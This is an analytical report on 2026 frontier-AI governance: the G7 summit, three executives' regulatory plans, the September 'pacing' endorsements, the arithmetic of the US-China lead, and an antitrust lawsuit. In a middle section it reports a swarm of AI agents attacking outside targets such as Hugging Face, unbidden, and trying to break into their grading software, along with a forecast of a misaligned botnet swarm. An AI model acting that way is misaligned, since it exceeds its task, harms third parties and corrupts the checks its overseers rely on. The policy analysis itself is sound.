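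The episode also led four rivals, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, to begin drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could find it. Such a scale might have helped on 12 June, when the government and Anthropic could not agree on whether Amazon's finding was serious. OpenAI was not among the partners Anthropic named.

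### Why other governments turned to sovereignty

The order alarmed everyone else because it had nothing to do with anything they had done. A bank in Toronto that had moved its software to Fable 5 that week would have lost access to the model on Friday evening because officials in Washington were worried about a report from Amazon.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on the way to Evian that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify", and that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to the Associated Press' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Sovereignty here means that a country controls its own supply of AI. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

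This trend began before the order. Earlier in June, Canada had announced a plan to help middle-sized powers develop an alternative to the biggest developers. The European Commission presented a package on technological sovereignty the same month, and Macron's government had already begun requiring civil servants to replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French system. These governments had lacked a good example of the danger until the Commerce Department supplied one just before the summit.

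### What happened at the lunch

The official theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence". Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Meta's Alexandr Wang attended with the heads of smaller developers: Cohere from Canada, Mistral from France, Black Forest Labs from Germany, Domyn from Italy, Sakana AI from Japan and Synthesia from the United Kingdom. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) interprets the guest list as a sign that the other members did not want to depend on American companies, since each country had its own developer there. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, came to offer all of these countries "sovereign" partnerships.

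Altman spoke first and suggested an international forum to set standards for advanced models, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Much of that account comes from OpenAI. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum for democratic countries, which he hoped would also secure their continued access to frontier models. An OpenAI official said that Carney compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. That board coordinates national financial regulators but cannot compel them, so Carney may have had in mind a forum with fairly limited powers.

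Two anonymous sources quoted in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) said that Amodei and Hassabis called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules. Amodei also asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". The three executives therefore made similar requests, but they made them separately and left without a joint text.

The governments did not adopt any of these ideas. They issued nine documents at Evian, according to the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, on subjects that included Ebola, drug smuggling and critical minerals. Frontier models have one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In it, the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" AI's opportunities and risks with supervisors, banks and technology companies.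 They also ask the G7's group of cybersecurity experts to share more information, "as appropriate", and encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. The paragraph creates no forum or standards body and gives no developer a duty to test anything. (Elsewhere in the statement, in a passage mostly about energy, the leaders call on all countries to avoid arbitrary export restrictions.)

Bitter reports a stronger commitment, to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models and algorithmic systems. The growth statement does not contain that phrase, which may come from the leaders' separate call for a safer digital space for minors. If so, the commitment would have a narrower purpose than testing frontier models for catastrophic risks.

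The leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would let approved countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restrictions, mainly to improve their cyberdefences. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that it was still under discussion when the summit ended. Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch that it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, evidently meaning American as well as European ones. She also praised American efforts to make companies release them responsibly.

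### Three plans in five weeks

Around the summit, each of the three executives published a plan of his own.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei proposes that the United States regulate frontier AI roughly as its Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. Anthropic had previously supported laws that required developers only to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei says that in 2023 and 2024 the risks were too unclear to write stricter rules well, and that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, a recent Anthropic model, have since made the risks clear. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would undergo mandatory tests in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Either a government agency or private organisations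 that the government authorises and inspects could run the tests. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only because of those four risks and with protections against political favouritism.

Altman's plan appeared in the Financial Times on 1 July and is mostly about relations between countries. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes its central proposal, a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse models' capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". Altman hoped the forum could also guard against commercial pressures that lead to unsafe racing. One of his precedents was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. He added that "citizens and their elected representatives must make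 the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* followed on 14 July with the most detailed design for an institution. He based it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to be sold in the United States. Hassabis said he wanted the body to be working before the end of the year, with a mostly independent board, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises FINRA, would also oversee the new body, according to a Bloomberg report cited by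 Fortune (2026).

| | Amodei | Altman, as reported | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | A federal regulator like the FAA | An international forum, partly modelled on the IAEA | An industry-funded standards body like FINRA |
| Who tests | A federal agency or licensed private testers | The forum provides expert analysis; no testing procedure reported | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories |
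| Can it block a release? | Yes, from the start | No such power reported; access depends on following the rules | Not at first; later, in the US market |
| Models covered | Those above a threshold of computing power | No threshold reported | Those above a threshold on benchmarks, from any country, open or closed |
| Federal government | Decides | Leads the forum | Supervises |
| Other countries | Democracies form a coalition, share chips and deny them to adversaries | Members get access to the technology | The American standards become a starting point for international ones |

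Suppose testers find that Northlight's new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Amodei's regulator could forbid the release that day. In the first stage of Hassabis's plan, the standards body could warn Northlight and work with it on a fix, but a determined company could release the model anyway. Altman's forum might eventually deny Northlight the benefits of membership, but it is unclear who would stop this model's release. SiliconANGLE pointed out that inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or a uranium plant, whereas developers train their models out of sight in data centres.

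The choice of threshold matters too. If Calder found a way to train an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the model might escape Amodei's tests, but Hassabis's benchmarks would probably catch it. Developers can tune a model to benchmarks they have seen, however, so Hassabis wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter and eventually have the body write its own in secret.

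None of the plans, as published or reported, would require anyone to stop training a model. Amodei's rules apply mainly to release, although he expects that tougher ones may be necessary if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had separately urged a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI. A pause that met both conditions would address the objection that led Anthropic in February to drop its promise to pause alone. Hassabis's plan goes furthest toward a pause, since his standards body could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers "if deemed necessary", but he does not say who would decide. The developers returned to the subject in September.

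### Why three similar plans are weaker than one text

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that all three executives wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and a US-led body to set the standards, but disagreed about whether the government alone should have the final say. This summary is fair but overstates how similar the plans are. Amodei's essay describes an American regulator and a coalition of sovereign democracies, and leaves open who would lead the coalition.

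Hassabis's plan drew an unusually warm reaction. Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella publicly praised it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called it "excellent" and said that everyone at the frontier now agreed that third parties should test AI systems.

If so, the companies could have signed a single sentence to that effect. Instead, they produced parallel statements, the second of the four degrees of joint position, with some compliments added, and did not have to reconcile their differences. That is a serious weakness because a law requiring independent testing has to specify who tests, which models count and who can stop a release, and the plans differ on these points. A company can sincerely support regulation and still oppose every bill that differs from its own version. Anthropic already had a version to defend, having published a legislative proposal alongside Amodei's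 essay and promised substantial money to support it.

February's military contracts had shown that OpenAI and Anthropic shared red lines but disagreed about who should define them. Shared support for "independent testing" could hide a similar disagreement, because Amodei proposed a regulator with power from the first day and Hassabis proposed voluntary reviews.

Because the plans were separate, the executives could publish them quickly, without negotiating away everything that one of them disliked, and legislators could compare three worked-out options. A common text might have been too vague to help anybody. But a government that wanted to resist regulation could also use the differences as a reason to wait, and the Trump administration was divided. According to Axios, it publicly opposed anything like a drug regulator for AI, while officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off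 approach was untenable. The White House adviser David Sacks had made sure that the June executive order stayed voluntary.

### A US-led body as an offer to other countries

The Americans have a good practical case for leading. Most frontier developers are American, so a standards body without the United States would have few of the most important models to test. Common rules would also spare companies from repeating similar tests in every country.

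But the main offer was access to American models, which Washington had just withdrawn without notice. A Canadian or French official could reasonably ask whether joining would prevent another withdrawal, and the published plans contain no assurance that it would. Amodei's coalition would leave each member "full authority over its own affairs", which for the United States presumably includes export controls. A guarantee of access might have made the offer much more attractive, but only the American government could give one, and at New Delhi it had rejected global governance of AI altogether.

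Countries outside the United States would also have limited influence over the rules. Hassabis proposes that the United States start the standards body and that other countries build on its work. By the time they joined, American officials and companies would have chosen the first benchmarks. A European developer such as Mistral would need to pass those benchmarks to sell a frontier model in the American market. The EU already had its own code of practice, which most of the same companies had signed.

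China is an even harder problem. Altman cited the IAEA as proof that rival powers can govern a dangerous technology together, and the agency did operate while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. Yet Lehane described the forum as one for democratic countries, and Amodei's coalition would try to deny chips to its adversaries. Amodei would admit less naturally aligned countries if they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world would eventually join. In the meantime, the arrangement would leave out China, the only other country with several frontier developers. Bitter considers this exclusion the main reason to doubt the legitimacy of the G7's approach.

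Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the executives' proposal if civil society and governments help write the standards and somebody enforces them. The Washington think tank, which receives donations from Google and Meta, calls the proposal self-serving because a single set of rules keeps the companies' market from fragmenting. It cites as a precedent the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignore the task force's standards risk being blacklisted, which can damage their standing in financial markets. A similar list for AI could put pressure on governments without a new treaty, but it would work only if the United States applied it to its own companies.

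### Do the plans protect the largest companies?

Critics of the plans fear regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to complete a complicated certification process. Start-ups and developers of open models, which anyone can download, would find it much harder. Sacks had raised the same objection to a licensing system.

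Hassabis's plan partly addresses this. It would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, and put representatives of open-source developers on the board. Amodei's plan would also exempt anyone who trains models with less computing power than its threshold. A ten-person company building a medical chatbot would probably have no contact with either regulator.

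The exemption is less helpful to a company that is about to catch up. Once its model reached the frontier, the company would face the same tests as Google with a fraction of the staff, and if the model were open, nobody could recall it after release. Hassabis also proposes that the existing frontier developers advise on the first tests and provide most of the money. He expects the official title of "Frontier Lab" to carry "significant prestige", which seems like a marketing advantage for those who already qualify.

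These are good reasons to change the design, such as by basing fees on revenue or giving new entrants free help with testing. They are weaker reasons to reject testing, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. The large developers did have a selfish motive for wanting regulation in the summer of 2026, but not necessarily a wish to crush start-ups. Two of them had just had releases restricted under a process with no published standard, and a predictable regulator would have made planning easier.

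## Four developers endorse a slower pace, September 2026

The three executives' plans dealt mainly with the release of models, but many of the people building those models were worried about the speed of development. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier developers, warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The employees wrote that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody had the tools for slowing down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan both signed.

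Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories (1,224 by then) wanted to be able to slow down later and were not asking anyone to slow down yet. By mid-September the heads of four developers had gone further, at least in words.

### A bad summer for the developers

Several security incidents made the worry more concrete. In the worst one, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Nobody had asked them to, and the attacks were unrelated to their task. The agents also tried to break into the software grading their performance. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Other developers, including Anthropic, had milder incidents of the same kind.

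Some senior researchers were already saying publicly that the pace could not last. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted Pachocki on 6 September as believing that no developer had solved alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki expected and hoped that "voluntary slowdowns" would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

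Two days later Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. "Neither company is acting responsibly", he wrote, and both were "gambling with our lives". The first post had 172 million views nine days later, when Mok (2026) published *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what people in the industry believed. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Mok cautions that such numbers are personal estimates. They are better evidence of the mood inside Anthropic than of the risk.

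With the midterm elections seven weeks away, legislators were also begging the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, to keep Congress in session and do something about AI, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and outlaw the most advanced systems. A developer that expected some kind of law had an interest in proposing a milder one first.

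### Nine hours on 12 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) at 10 a.m. Eastern time on a Saturday. In it, he argued that the whole industry should slow down and proposed three steps for doing so. He committed Anthropic to the first step, giving outside evaluators continuing access to the company.

About an hour later Elon Musk quoted Amodei's announcement and wrote, "Dario is right". This surprised people because Musk had stayed out of the industry's recent calls for a slowdown, although he had signed a 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause. At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reproduces the post, in which he also called the evaluators a great idea and promised that OpenAI would "do the same". At 7 p.m. Hassabis wrote that "the details need working through, but the direction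 is correct" and linked to his own proposal for a standards body.

The headlines were about four developers agreeing to slow down, but the four men endorsed rather different things.

| Executive | Position on the essay | Promise made that day |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Wrote it | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic, whatever its rivals do |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | Agreed, without saying with which part | None |
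| Altman, OpenAI | Agreed that developers need to pace | Embedded evaluators at OpenAI |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agreed with the direction but not yet the details | None |

None of them promised to slow a model's training or delay a release by any stated amount. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed with Amodei. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, had spoken against a slowdown two days earlier.

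These were parallel statements, the second of the four degrees on the scale of joint positions. The executives never signed a joint text, and any of them could withdraw his post without asking the others. Their employees had done more in July by signing a common text. But the September statements went beyond the compliments that followed Hassabis's plan, because two bitter rivals promised the same practical measure within three hours, and that measure lets outsiders see how they work. Each made the promise to the public, so neither can complain if the other's evaluators leave. A lawsuit filed six days later nevertheless alleged that the developers' leaders had made an illegal agreement.

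### Weeks of private contact

The posts came so quickly that Mok thought they almost seemed coordinated. A few days later, Chris Lehane of OpenAI told a briefing in Washington that his company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*. OpenAI representatives also told reporters that they had talked with other developers, including Anthropic and Google, about pausing development, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

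This is weak evidence that they planned that Saturday together. The accounts come only from OpenAI and don't include who took part or whether anyone agreed to anything. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI among the participants, yet Musk was the first to respond. A joint announcement would probably also have been more uniform, whereas one executive responded with three words and another expressed a reservation about details.

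Members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, had already agreed to share information about dangerous flaws. The contacts about a pause matter more because they concern what each company will build and when. Lehane compared the work to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. That comparison fits the sharing of information about flaws, but it does not fit a pause, because airlines do not agree with one another to fly more slowly.

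### Why Amodei changed his mind about speed

Amodei wrote that the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, and studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can do both, so researchers can learn from them. He thought even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment.

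Amodei gave two reasons for urgency. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI, which then helps build its own successor faster. He said this had been speeding up progress drastically since about the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

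The forecast about the botnet is a judgement that Amodei does not support with a calculation. His argument depends only on the weaker claim that agents which attack the wrong targets become more dangerous as they get better at attacking, and that claim is hard to dispute.

### Step one: evaluators with office badges

Each frontier developer would give a team of outsiders, such as METR, nearly the same access as an employee. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), also from the Associated Press, the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products.

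Suppose Northlight, one of the two imaginary developers, promises that no model will run its own training experiments without a person reviewing them. An embedded evaluator could check this by reading the logs and asking the engineers, but an outside tester who receives the finished model could not. Amodei therefore considers the first step the key to verifying all the others. Anthropic and OpenAI each began introducing embedded evaluators that autumn.

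Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. David Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks the comparison fails. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he wrote that bank supervisors have an effect because the government backs them with serious penalties, and that evaluators a company invites in have no such backing.

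The earlier example of Northlight and Calder shows when this objection applies. In the version where each company does better by racing whatever the other does, evaluators alone would change nothing, because getting caught deters nobody unless a penalty follows. In the milder version, the obstacle is distrust, and evaluators who report publicly could remove it without any penalty. Nobody knows which version is closer to the real industry. Amodei seems to accept that invitations are not enough, since he also asked governments to require the same access at every frontier developer.

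### Step two: limits among developers in democracies

In the second step, frontier developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". The limits would restrict competition much more than the standards. Northlight and Calder could both accept a standard test for hacking ability and still race each other to pass it, whereas a limit on how much of their research they hand over to AI would restrict the race. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

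President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. OpenAI said it backed proposals from members of both parties in Congress, but Kitson thought they were unlikely to pass before the end of the year because the House was about to leave for the elections and would then turn to military spending. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

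### Step three: agreements with rival governments

In the third step, the United States and other democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei ranked three possible agreements by difficulty:

1. *A ban on a few obviously dangerous uses*, such as using AI to produce biological weapons. No government gives up much by accepting this, because an engineered epidemic could reach its own population.
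2. *Testing before release*, possibly through a global standards body, for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. This is harder because each government would have to trust tests that the other side may have run, and a good test of hacking ability reveals how well a model can hack.
3. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* Each side would have to restrain the process most likely to give it a decisive lead.

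Amodei argued that a country slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might gain a lot of safety. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side able to deter the other. The comparison holds for the motive behind such a treaty but not for its verification, because satellites could count missile silos but can't measure how much of a company's research its own models are doing. Verification would probably need something like embedded evaluators in both countries.

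### How much delay the lead over China can buy

Amodei himself said that the second step, pacing within democracies, is limited by the lead that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If the companies slow down by more than that lead, Chinese developers who have not slowed down will overtake them. Anthropic had argued earlier in the year that whoever builds the strongest systems first will influence how everyone uses them, and that this responsibility belongs with elected governments. It would therefore see being overtaken as a disaster and not just a commercial setback.

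A little arithmetic makes the constraint clearer. Suppose the American developers are *L* months ahead and the Chinese ones continue at full speed. If the Americans slow to a fraction *r* of full speed, they lose 1 − *r* months of their lead every month, and it is gone after

*L*/(1 − *r*) months.

With a three-month lead, the American developers could go at half speed for six months or at three-quarters speed for a year. Either way, when the Chinese developers catch up, the Americans are three months behind where they would otherwise have been. A gentler slowdown can last longer, but the total delay is always *L*, the length of the lead.

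A three-month lead would fall far short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for, and a one-year lead would only just cover the lower end of that range.

Outsiders can compare only the models that developers in the two countries have released, which is an imperfect guide to the real lead. American developers keep some systems internal and limit access to others. Anthropic, for example, gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of trusted organisations. Leaving out such models probably makes the American lead look shorter than it is, although Chinese developers can also keep their best models to themselves.

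Benchmarks can also mislead, because a developer that trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation, can catch up on the tests faster than in the ability to invent the next model. Anthropic said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). If that is right, the arithmetic above is a little too pessimistic, because Chinese developers who learn from American models would slow down somewhat if progress on those models slowed.

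Pacing would also distort the measurement. If American developers slowed down by holding finished models back for longer safety tests, the gap between publicly released models would shrink even though their real lead had not. Opponents could then cite the smaller gap as proof that pacing was failing.

The idea of a single lead has a more basic problem. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States needs to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a small advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy or engineering talent. A country that is three months behind in models but builds far more robots might not consider itself behind. Amodei could answer that with recursive self-improvement, a few months' lead may matter far more because progress is accelerating. But if so, giving up any of that lead to slow down would also be riskier.

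### Two ways to gain more time

Developers who want a longer delay than the US lead over China allows can try to extend that lead or get China to slow down too. Amodei wants to do both. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) reports that he proposed measures to hold back Chinese developers, which he expected to give the United States a much larger lead during the three to five years he thought would matter most. Anthropic had already called for tighter export controls in July.

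The same Chinese state newspaper quoted Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator in China, who called the argument biased and contradictory because Amodei admits that pacing the whole world would require China's cooperation while asking for measures to hold China back. The newspaper has its own reasons for attacking export controls, but those two aims are in tension. Every restriction that gives American developers a few more months under step two also gives Beijing another reason to suspect that step three is meant to keep it behind. One possible defence is that China would have more reason to accept a speed limit if it expected to lose the race, though it would also have more reason to doubt that the United States, once far ahead, would keep to one.

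Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes scenarios about advanced AI, draws the opposite conclusion from the same constraint. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so an international deal is probably necessary. Lifland says the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that it is serious, then negotiate. If the talks failed, Lifland says, it should resume as slowly as it could without losing.

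Amodei considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. Much of this disagreement depends on how long it will take to learn to align very capable systems. A somewhat larger lead and some domestic rules might provide enough time if it takes a year or two, but if it takes a decade, step two can't succeed without step three.

### Who gains from a slowdown

Other critics cared less about whether the plan would work than about who had proposed it. Karpf (2026) argued in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself, however sincere its leaders are. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

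David Sacks, on the other side of politics, had a similar suspicion. In a post late that Saturday, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained to the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was once again pushing aside existing dangers, such as military AI systems already used to kill people. Superintelligence was a more comfortable subject for the developers than military contracts, which they had spent February arguing about.

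Anthropic replied, correctly, that it had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. On the day of the essay, Altman also announced that OpenAI would not go public that year, saying it had too much safety work to do. The pause and the delay are better answers than a statement of good intentions because OpenAI gave something up in each case, though an unsteady stock market may have made the delay easier to accept.

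Self-interest explains some of the four endorsements better than others. It easily explains Anthropic's, since a leader benefits if everyone slows down and keeps their places. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that is behind always races, yet OpenAI and SpaceXAI agreed with Anthropic while trailing it. The simplest explanation is that agreeing did not require them to slow down. Musk promised nothing, and OpenAI's promise of evaluators, though more substantial, did not limit the company's speed.

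The election explains some of the timing. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Still, the employees' statement dated from July, the Hugging Face incident happened in the summer, and Anthropic did not choose when Coxon resigned, so a company could have been afraid of its own technology as well as of Congress.

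Sacks's dare is a fair test of sincerity but a poor policy. He was asking each company to stop while its rivals carried on, which Anthropic had said in February it would no longer do. A company that declines may be insincere or may expect its rivals to take advantage, and an outsider cannot easily tell which.

### What "slow" would mean

Two months after the essay, Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing meant or how to carry it out. As a result, opponents accuse its supporters of wanting things they do not want, and supporters claim benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

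Amodei's essay allows for this confusion. He wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. He also wrote that pacing means taking adequate time to make models safe and having outsiders confirm it, not halting training or technical progress. Under the second description, a developer whose safety work is quick enough need not slow down. Hassabis and Musk could have had either version in mind when they agreed.

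The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on what the developers limit. If Northlight and Calder delay every release by three months, the public gets more protection, but both companies can still use their newest models internally to build the next ones. If they cap the computing power for each training run, they can still improve their methods and get more from the same computing power. They could also restrict only automated AI research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August, favours a restriction this narrow, aimed only at the kinds of development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, but leaves open whether even this would do more good than harm.

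Amodei gave more detail on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), this time as principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. The speed limit and pacing are now separate items, which helps because a legislator could support the speed limit without having to settle the question of pacing.

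A speed limit also needs a measure of progress. A cap on computing power would miss improvements in method, so lawmakers could instead limit how fast models' scores on capability tests rise. Developers would then have to agree on the tests, and somebody would have to see the results for unreleased models. Those results are among a developer's most commercially sensitive information, and competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other about their plans.

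## Whether competition law permits rivals to agree on safety

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these chatbots, hoping to represent paying subscribers across the United States. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs accuse the four companies of illegally agreeing to slow down AI development, which they say would make a subscription worth less.

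The evidence Huamani describes is all public. The plaintiffs say the coordination began to take shape with the July statement in which employees of several developers described the pressure not to slow down alone, and largely took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis each endorsed Amodei's proposals. The plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which rivals agree on restraint instead of each answering for its own conduct. They do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

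None of the companies had commented when the Associated Press reported the suit the next day. Their most obvious defence is that they never agreed to anything. Defendants in such cases usually ask the judge to dismiss the complaint before they have to hand over internal documents. The judge then decides whether the complaint plausibly describes an agreement.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American competition law of 1890, prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Rivals violate it only if they agree, though the agreement need not be written. A company can slow its AI development without violating section 1, even if it decides to do so after seeing a rival slow down. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a complaint that alleged only that telephone companies had behaved alike, because each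 company could have had its own reasons.

The subscribers' best precedent is probably *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, listing all eight as recipients, and asked them to impose the same restrictions on competing cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy even without proof that the distributors had spoken to one another, because each knew that the plan depended on the others and went along with it.

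Amodei's essay is somewhat like that letter, and "Dario is right" is somewhat like an acceptance. But the distributors did what the letter asked, whereas none of the four executives promised to delay anything. Two of them promised only embedded evaluators, which do not limit what a company makes or sells. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, which is difficult if their chatbots did not get worse.

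The private talks about a pause that OpenAI disclosed are legally riskier for the companies than the posts. If two of the participants later paused at the same time, a court would find it harder to put this down to coincidence, although the talks themselves are not an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, can also act against an invitation to collude that no rival accepts. It did so in 2006 after the chief executive of Valassis, which made newspaper advertising inserts, used an earnings call to propose ending a price war with a competitor.

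### When safety is no defence

Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a coordinated pause has the form of an agreement to limit output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

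A court might still apply the rule of reason to a pause, because judges are sometimes reluctant to condemn an unfamiliar arrangement outright. The developers would then face the precedent of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, and the society argued that price competition would lead engineers to do cheaper and more dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". It did not need to decide whether low bids made buildings unsafe, because Congress had already determined that competition was good for the public, and any exception for engineering had to come from Congress.

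The argument that somebody will build something catastrophic if all developers compete at full speed is very close to the engineers' argument. Developers would do better to argue that an agreement improves competition. For example, customers can't easily tell which of two models is safer, and a common test would let them compare. This is a good reason to agree on a test, but it doesn't justify agreeing to a delay.

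Felstead sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought anything from the developers. But a company's lawyers have to advise it before any court has accepted this argument. If they are wrong, the company could face years of litigation and have to pay three times the damage it caused.

### The right to lobby together

Under the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, competitors may jointly ask the government for almost anything, including a law that would hurt their rivals. The doctrine is named after two Supreme Court cases. The first, from 1961, involved railways that had run a publicity campaign for laws against the trucking industry. The second, from 1965, extended the protection to lobbying executive officials. The doctrine does not cover sham petitions, such as baseless lawsuits filed only to hinder a competitor.

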